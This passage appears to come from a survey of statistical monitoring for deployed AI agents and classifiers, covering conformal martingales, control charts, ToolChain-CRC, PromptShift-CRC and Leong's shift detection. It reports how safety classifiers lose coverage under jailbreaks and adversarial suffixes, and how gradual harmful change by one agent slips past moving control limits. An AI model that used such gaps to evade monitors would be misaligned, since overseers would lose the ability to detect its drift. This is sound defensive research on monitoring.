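A gambler who always bets $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ would probably never reach that point. This bet relies on very small p-values, which remain rare even after the share has doubled, so the stake would still typically fall by 11% per run. Milder bets work better for small changes but react more slowly to large ones.

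Operators rarely know the size of a change in advance, so they usually spread the stake over several bets. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the multiplier $1+\epsilon(p-0.5)$, where ε is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones, or 0 to make no bet. It divides the stake among five strategies that move money between these bets at different speeds. One strategy redistributes its money equally before every run, so its gains and losses cancel and the total never falls below 0.2. In a test on synthetic data, this mixture detected changes slightly sooner than a single strategy.

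### Separating tolerable changes from harmful ones

An ordinary test martingale reacts to any change in the scores, including one caused by a harmless change in the tasks. Prinster and colleagues use two martingales to distinguish such harmless changes from others. One uses only the inputs and measures how far each is from its nearest neighbours in earlier data. The other is based on the model's errors.

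When the first martingale shows that the inputs have changed, a classifier begins to estimate weights for the new mix of inputs, as in Tibshirani and colleagues' correction. The second martingale then uses these weights in its p-values. If the weights fully explain the change, these p-values stay uniform and there is no alarm.

| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | The inputs changed, and reweighting corrects for it |
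| Detects a change | Alarm | The inputs changed too much to correct |
| Detects no change | Alarm | The response to the same input changed |

At the shop, a rise in complaints should produce the first result, and a model update should produce the third. But if both happened in the same week, the method would give the second result and attribute the change to the customers, even though the agent had changed too.

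Prinster and colleagues replayed three public datasets, on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials, and introduced the shifts themselves. In one test, the patients became younger and better educated after the 500th case. Coverage stayed at or above 90%, so no alarm was needed. On average over 200 repetitions, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted martingale adapted and did not.

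They then changed the outcomes for given inputs and compared the weighted martingale with methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track the miss rate directly. The first two columns of results use a 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm. The last two allow one every 20,000 cases on average. All four give the average number of cases between the change and the alarm:

| Data | Martingale | Miss-rate test | Martingale with restarts | Miss-rate change detector |
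|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict limit, the martingale detected the change three to five times as fast. This may be partly because it responds to any change in the errors, not only to more misses. With the looser guarantee, the gap was much smaller, and there was none on the bicycle data. The change came only 100 cases after monitoring began, so these delays do not show how the martingale would perform after months of normal behaviour.

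In these tests, the weighted martingale detected changes about as quickly as the ordinary one but raised fewer unnecessary alarms. On mildly corrupted images of handwritten digits, it averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms, compared with 25.4 for the ordinary martingale. On mildly corrupted photographs of objects, the averages were 12.2 and 34.3. The weighted martingale missed slightly more changes in both of these tests, but slightly fewer when the photographs were severely corrupted. In some of the photograph tests, Prinster and colleagues added corrupted images to the weighted martingale's validation data to improve its weights, which gave it an advantage.

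The false-alarm guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Once the weighted martingale begins to adapt, it uses a fixed calibration set, so the exact guarantee covers only the first weighted p-value. Prinster and colleagues extend it to later p-values by assuming that the calibration set is large enough to represent the true distribution of errors.

Earlier versions of the paper also omitted a necessary condition from the main theorem. The condition is that a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Without it, a gambler can make an average profit of 8.3% on a bet even though every p-value is individually uniform. The corrected theorem still covers the shifts in the experiments, where the observations were independent. An agent with a memory could easily violate the condition, because its next run may depend on the last one. Prinster and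 colleagues did not test any agents and list them as future work.

### Conformal control charts

Factories have monitored production with control charts since the 1920s, usually with limits three standard deviations from the mean. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) replaces these limits with a conformal quantile of the distance from the median. Setting α = 0.0027 gives the same false-alarm rate as three-standard-deviation limits on normally distributed data. This setting requires at least 370 calibration runs and produces about 27 false alarms in a day of 10,000 normal runs.

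Burger computes the median from the calibration data, which makes the limit slightly too low. Building a reference profile from the calibration runs would have the same effect.

A second chart plots conformal p-values with a line at α, so staff can follow a complicated score without understanding the model behind it. A third chart plots prediction intervals whose width depends on the expected size of the forecast error. Burger suggests treating a sudden widening, or "uncertainty spike", as an early warning. At the shop, the intervals might widen when customers start asking about an unfamiliar product, before the agent has made any mistakes.

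The evidence comes from simulations in which the mean of normal or exponential data shifts. In these simulations, the conformal chart flags more points than the standard one. Burger leaves tests in real factories to later work. These charts test each point separately, so they do not accumulate evidence of a small, lasting change as a martingale does.

### What an alarm is evidence of

A test martingale that reaches 100 is strong evidence against exchangeability, but the agent may not have changed. If the shop gets more complaints every Monday, the scores are not exchangeable even in an ordinary month. A gambler who learned the weekly pattern could make money from it without any change in the agent.

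In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models in general, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback, and each prompt may depend on the conversation so far. Xie therefore proposes looking for a change in how each score depends on the past, instead of assuming that scores are exchangeable until something goes wrong. The paper is a discussion and reports no experiments. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises a similar concern about monitoring models that adapt while in use and produce the scores themselves.

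The shop can remove some of this dependence before it starts betting by comparing Mondays only with other Mondays, or by using scores from the fixed set of test requests it gives the agent every week. But the test requests provide far fewer scores than live traffic and cannot reveal problems that occur only with real customers.

Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including human review, recalibration, a switch to a fallback system and suspension of the affected feature. The old coverage guarantee may no longer hold, so the operator may have to suspend it and rebuild it on new data. The operator should find out what changed before recalibrating, because otherwise faulty behaviour could fall within the new limit.

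## Controlled experiments: intervals under deliberately introduced shift

When alarms increase in a live system, the operator seldom knows when the change began or what caused it. Researchers who introduce the change themselves know both, so they can measure how many errors a limit lets through before and after the change, how long a detector takes to react, and how often the system has to refuse a task or call a person.

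### Calibrating on complete runs

The shop's agent may write a perfectly good reply about the wrong order. A score based only on the reply would miss this, so Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate on complete runs. Each step, such as retrieving a document or calling a tool, gets a risk score $S_{i,j}$ between 0 and 1. The score for the run is

$$S_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - S_{i,j}).$$

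Three steps with risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 give a run score of 0.51. Long runs score high even if every step has a low risk: 20 steps with a risk of 0.05 each give 0.64. The system accepts a run if its score is at most a threshold λ. Otherwise it intervenes, which may mean refusing to answer, retrieving again or asking a person.

The threshold comes from conformal risk control (*Conformal Risk Control*, 2022), which controls the average of a loss instead of the probability of a miss. The loss can be any bounded loss that cannot rise as the rule becomes more cautious. The method picks the least cautious rule whose average calibration loss, including one worst-case loss for the new run, is at most α. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

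In ToolChain-CRC, the loss is 1 if the system accepts a run that failed at any step and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration runs and α = 0.08, the system can use the highest threshold at which it accepts no more than 79 failed runs. A person or reliable software must first label every step of those 999 runs.

Opoku and Banahene tested the method by making retrieval and tool use harder partway through a stream of tasks. They compared it with a rule calibrated only on the final answer and with a whole-run rule that did not adapt to drift. The target was 8%:

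| Test | Accepted failures, final answer only | Accepted failures, whole run | Accepted failures, whole run with drift adaptation | Interventions, final answer only | Interventions, with drift adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool use | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 57% | 68% |
| Retrieval from public text | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45% | 69% |
| Scripted question answering | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 59% | 58% |
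| "Live" agent benchmark | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 56% | 86% |

The failure rates are for the period after the shift. The intervention rates for the simulation cover the whole stream.

In every test except the last, nearly all the improvement came from scoring the whole run, and drift adaptation added little. Scripted question answering gives the clearest evidence, because the whole-run method intervened about as often as the final-answer rule but accepted far fewer failures. In the simulation, the method accepted far fewer failures than the target allowed, so it stopped more runs than necessary. Over 20 repetitions, the three rules averaged 11.0%, 2.4% and 1.9%.

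The last test is "live" only in that a program carries out each step, without calling a language model. The program retrieves passages from SQuAD, a public set of reading-comprehension questions, uses a counting tool when needed, and checks whether the passage supports the answer. The paper concludes that accepted failures fall below the target once calibration includes retrieval and tool use, but in this test the whole-run rule without drift adaptation had an accepted-failure rate of 22.9%, higher than the 14.5% for a rule based on the prompt and retrieval alone.

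After the shift, the system accepted 13.6% of tasks. Accepted runs that had failed made up 5.5% of all tasks, or about 40% of the accepted ones. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of tasks, so at most 8.6% of runs were sound. The system accepted sound runs in 8.1% of tasks, which means it stopped very few of them. The high intervention rate mainly reflects the agent's poor performance, which would lead an operator to take it out of service.

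### Estimating the drift term

For use after a shift, ToolChain-CRC has a second, approximate guarantee. It gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones and limits the share of accepted failures, with probability at least 1−δ, to

$$\alpha + L\,W_1(P_t, P_{w,t}).$$

Here $P_t$ is the distribution of the current runs' features, and $P_{w,t}$ is the distribution of the weighted calibration runs' features. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. $L$ is the most that the failure risk can change per unit of distance.

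To get this guarantee, the threshold must keep the weighted calibration loss at or below α − ε, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{2 n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

and m is the number of candidate thresholds. The live benchmark had an average effective sample size of 321. With 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.05, ε would be 0.109. That is more than the whole target of 0.08, so no threshold could qualify. The method would need an effective sample of about 594 runs before any could.

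Both parts of the drift term also have to come from data. Opoku and Banahene measure the distance as the gap between the average features of current runs and the weighted average for calibration runs. To estimate L, they take pairs of calibration runs or groups of runs, divide each pair's difference in failures by the distance between its features, and use a high percentile of the results.

Opoku and Banahene tested this on a simulated stream, using groups of 60 runs and the 90th percentile, and estimated L at 0.246. After the shift, the median drift margin, which adds ε to the drift term, was 0.675. Adding the 8% target gives a limit of 75.5% on accepted failures. But the system was already intervening in 97.7% of runs, so accepted failures could not exceed 2.3%, and the observed rate was 0.3%. They call the margin a warning score and do not claim that it certifies the risk.

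The estimated margin can also be too small. If half the shop's customers began writing much longer requests and the other half much shorter ones, the distribution of lengths would change but the average might not. Slopes measured on past runs cannot show how much harm a new kind of tool failure will do.

### Similar cases or recent ones

Opoku and Banahene found in *PromptShift-CRC* that weighting past prompts by similarity gave no consistent advantage over ordinary ACI with a well-chosen window. Their rule combines these weights with ACI's updates and relies more on recent prompts when the current one is unfamiliar. The score is the risk of each response, such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

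They built five kinds of simulated stream, each with three abrupt changes, and ran each 30 times with a 90% coverage target. The miss rate after a change covers the next 150 steps:

| Method | Overall coverage | Miss rate after a change | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 33.4% | 80.2% | 0.450 |
| Recent window, no update | 85.4% | 31.1% | 0.758 |
| ACI with a short window | 90.1% | 8.8% | 0.764 |
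| PromptShift-CRC | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.760 |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 87.9% | 21.4% | 0.762 |
| DtACI | 90.9% | 7.9% | 0.741 |

The online update accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, PromptShift-CRC missed more than twice as often after a change. The full method had a slightly lower limit but slightly more misses than ACI on an equally short window. DtACI had both a lower limit and fewer misses.

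The results on real model outputs were similar. Opoku and Banahene had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continue 4,000 prompts and used the toxicity of each continuation as the score. They grouped the prompts into four bands of toxicity and presented one band after another. After a change of band, a fixed limit missed 14.4% of the time, PromptShift-CRC 9.5%, and ACI with the same short window 10.0%. ACI with longer windows missed 9.3–9.5%, so PromptShift-CRC's small advantage over ACI with the short window came from window length. A second language model and toxicity classifier gave much the same result.

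On MMLU, the broad knowledge test, every method, even the fixed limit, reached the target, but the limits were useless in practice. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was so often confidently wrong that the 90th percentile of its risk was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four subject areas. A system that intervened whenever the limit exceeded 0.5 would have done so on at least 99.9% of questions.

Opoku and Banahene also made the similarity weights more selective, in case the original weights were too even to help. Of 146 comparisons with ACI at an equally strict limit, two met the preset criterion for an improvement, and both improvements were about half a percentage point. They estimate that chance alone would produce about three such results, so they treat these two as a lead for further testing.

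PromptShift-CRC does have the practical advantage that the operator doesn't have to choose a window. The best window for ACI was the shortest on the simulated streams and the longest on the toxicity data. PromptShift-CRC never did as badly as ACI with its worst window.

The distance between current and past prompts was a poor early warning of misses. Its AUROC for predicting them was 0.51 on MMLU and 0.43–0.44 on the two toxicity streams, where the most unfamiliar prompts had fewer misses than the rest. This is a reason to be cautious about the similar warning score in ToolChain-CRC. That score uses features of whole runs, which may be more informative than the wording of a prompt, but its usefulness as a predictor still needs a direct test.

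### Detecting a shift and correcting for it

Many AI services use a safety classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a prompt or response is harmful. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested how quickly a monitor detects that a classifier's scores have changed, and whether recalibration then restores coverage.

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other sets:

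- harmful prompts that a language model had rephrased
- versions in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore
- long texts with a harmful passage somewhere inside
- jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety rules) from public collections
- harmful prompts with a computer-generated suffix

With four classifiers, 20 random seeds and two window lengths, this made 800 configurations.

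The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold. Leong set the threshold using 50 harmless streams, so it has no conformal guarantee.

All 800 streams eventually raised an alarm. In 694 (86.8%), the first alarm came after the shift and a matching harmless stream raised no alarm. The other 106 had an alarm before the shift, an alarm on the harmless stream, or both, so the problem was false alarms rather than missed shifts. The average delay was 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one. Across pairings of classifier and shift, the average delay ranged from 24 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

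Depending on the classifier, 2.0–9.5% of the harmless 500-prompt streams raised a false alarm. A service that receives 10,000 prompts a month handles 20 streams of that length. If false alarms were independent across streams, the chance of at least one a month would be 33% at the lowest rate and 86% at the highest.

The streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which should change even a perfect classifier's scores, so these alarms do not mean that a classifier had become less accurate. The long texts show that the monitor can also react to new kinds of harmless text. Leong's software cut them to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300, yet the average delay was still only 25–47 prompts.

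After an alarm, the system tries to restore coverage with Tibshirani and colleagues' weights. For each prompt, it produces a set of plausible labels ("harmful", "harmless", both or neither) and refuses to decide unless the set contains exactly one. Leong calibrated on 300 harmless prompts with a 90% target and tested three of the shifts on 200 prompts each. Each cell below gives coverage after the shift, without and then with the new weights:

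| Classifier | Before the shift | Jailbreaks | Rephrased prompts | Added suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

Only DeBERTa improved by more than 10 percentage points, and only on two of the shifts. A second model estimates the weights from the classifier's internal representation of each prompt, a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers. With that many numbers and only a few hundred prompts, the model could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly for every classifier except DeBERTa. Every calibration prompt then got the same minimum weight of 0.1, so the weighting could not correct for the shift.

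The effective sample size did not reveal this failure, because all the weights were equal and it was therefore at its maximum of about 300. In ToolChain-CRC, a low effective size is a warning that too few calibration runs support the limit, but Leong's result shows that a high one may mean the weighting has stopped working. An operator should therefore check the weights as well.

Reducing each representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised coverage on jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test whether this also restores coverage on the other shifts.

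Even perfect weights would not guarantee coverage in this experiment, because the correct label changed along with the text. All the calibration prompts were harmless, and all the shifted ones were labelled harmful. Scores for harmless prompts don't show how a classifier will score harmful ones, however an operator weights them. A better calibration set would contain both kinds, with a separate limit for each label.

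Leong also did not measure how often the system abstained. A set containing both labels always includes the right one, so DeBERTa's 98.5% coverage on jailbreaks may have come with many abstentions.

### When the agents are supposed to change

An agent that learns will change its behaviour even if nothing is wrong. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports a simulation of this with five agents that used GPT-4o mini. The agents answered 50 questions, 40 with fixed answers and ten with answers that kept changing, and could ask one another for information. Agents that stuck to their first stored answer soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better, so in this setting an agent had to change to stay accurate.

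The monitor compares all the agents' answers over time and reduces the state of the group to one number per step. Helm and colleagues set limits two and three standard deviations from the mean of that number. One version took the mean and standard deviation from steps 100 to 300 and kept them fixed, while the other recalculated them from the latest 200 steps. These limits are not conformal and have no distribution-free guarantee, but anyone building a conformal monitor has to make the same choice between fixed and recent reference data.

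The fixed limits raised repeated alarms as the agents kept up with the changing facts, while the moving limits raised few. Helm and colleagues then made one agent give bad answers. When its behaviour changed abruptly, the moving limits produced several alarms in a row. When it changed gradually, the limits moved with the score and most values stayed inside them. During this gradual change, the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and stayed low. In a larger set of simulations, with 100 repetitions of each condition and a simple formula in place of the language model, the slower change again caused fewer alarms.

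Even an abrupt change stops causing extra alarms once the moving window contains only data from after the change. Staff have at most 200 steps to investigate before the new behaviour becomes the baseline.

Helm and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that moving limits of this kind can absorb slow harmful change. One assumption is that normal scores are independent and come from a single distribution, which they acknowledge their own simulation does not satisfy. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect all harmful change.

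Helm and colleagues tested only the moving limits on the bad agent, so the experiments do not show whether fixed limits would have been more useful against it. A chart that raises alarms because of normal learning does little to help staff recognise a harmful change. The monitor would also have to work differently in live use, because it calculates each step's score using answers from later steps.

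An operator could partly solve this problem by setting a fixed limit for the 40 questions whose correct answers stay the same and a moving limit for the other ten. Once the agents have learned the 40 fixed answers, a lasting change in how they respond to those questions cannot be a response to new facts. These questions would work much like the test requests that the shop repeats every week. Helm and colleagues combined all 50 questions in one score, so their results do not show how well separate limits would work. Harmful changes that affected only the other ten questions would still be hard to tell from learning.

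*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that when conformal prediction was calibrated on models answering alone, coverage fell from 90% to 74% once the models read other agents' unanimous wrong answers. Operators should therefore also calibrate agents in the groups they will work in.
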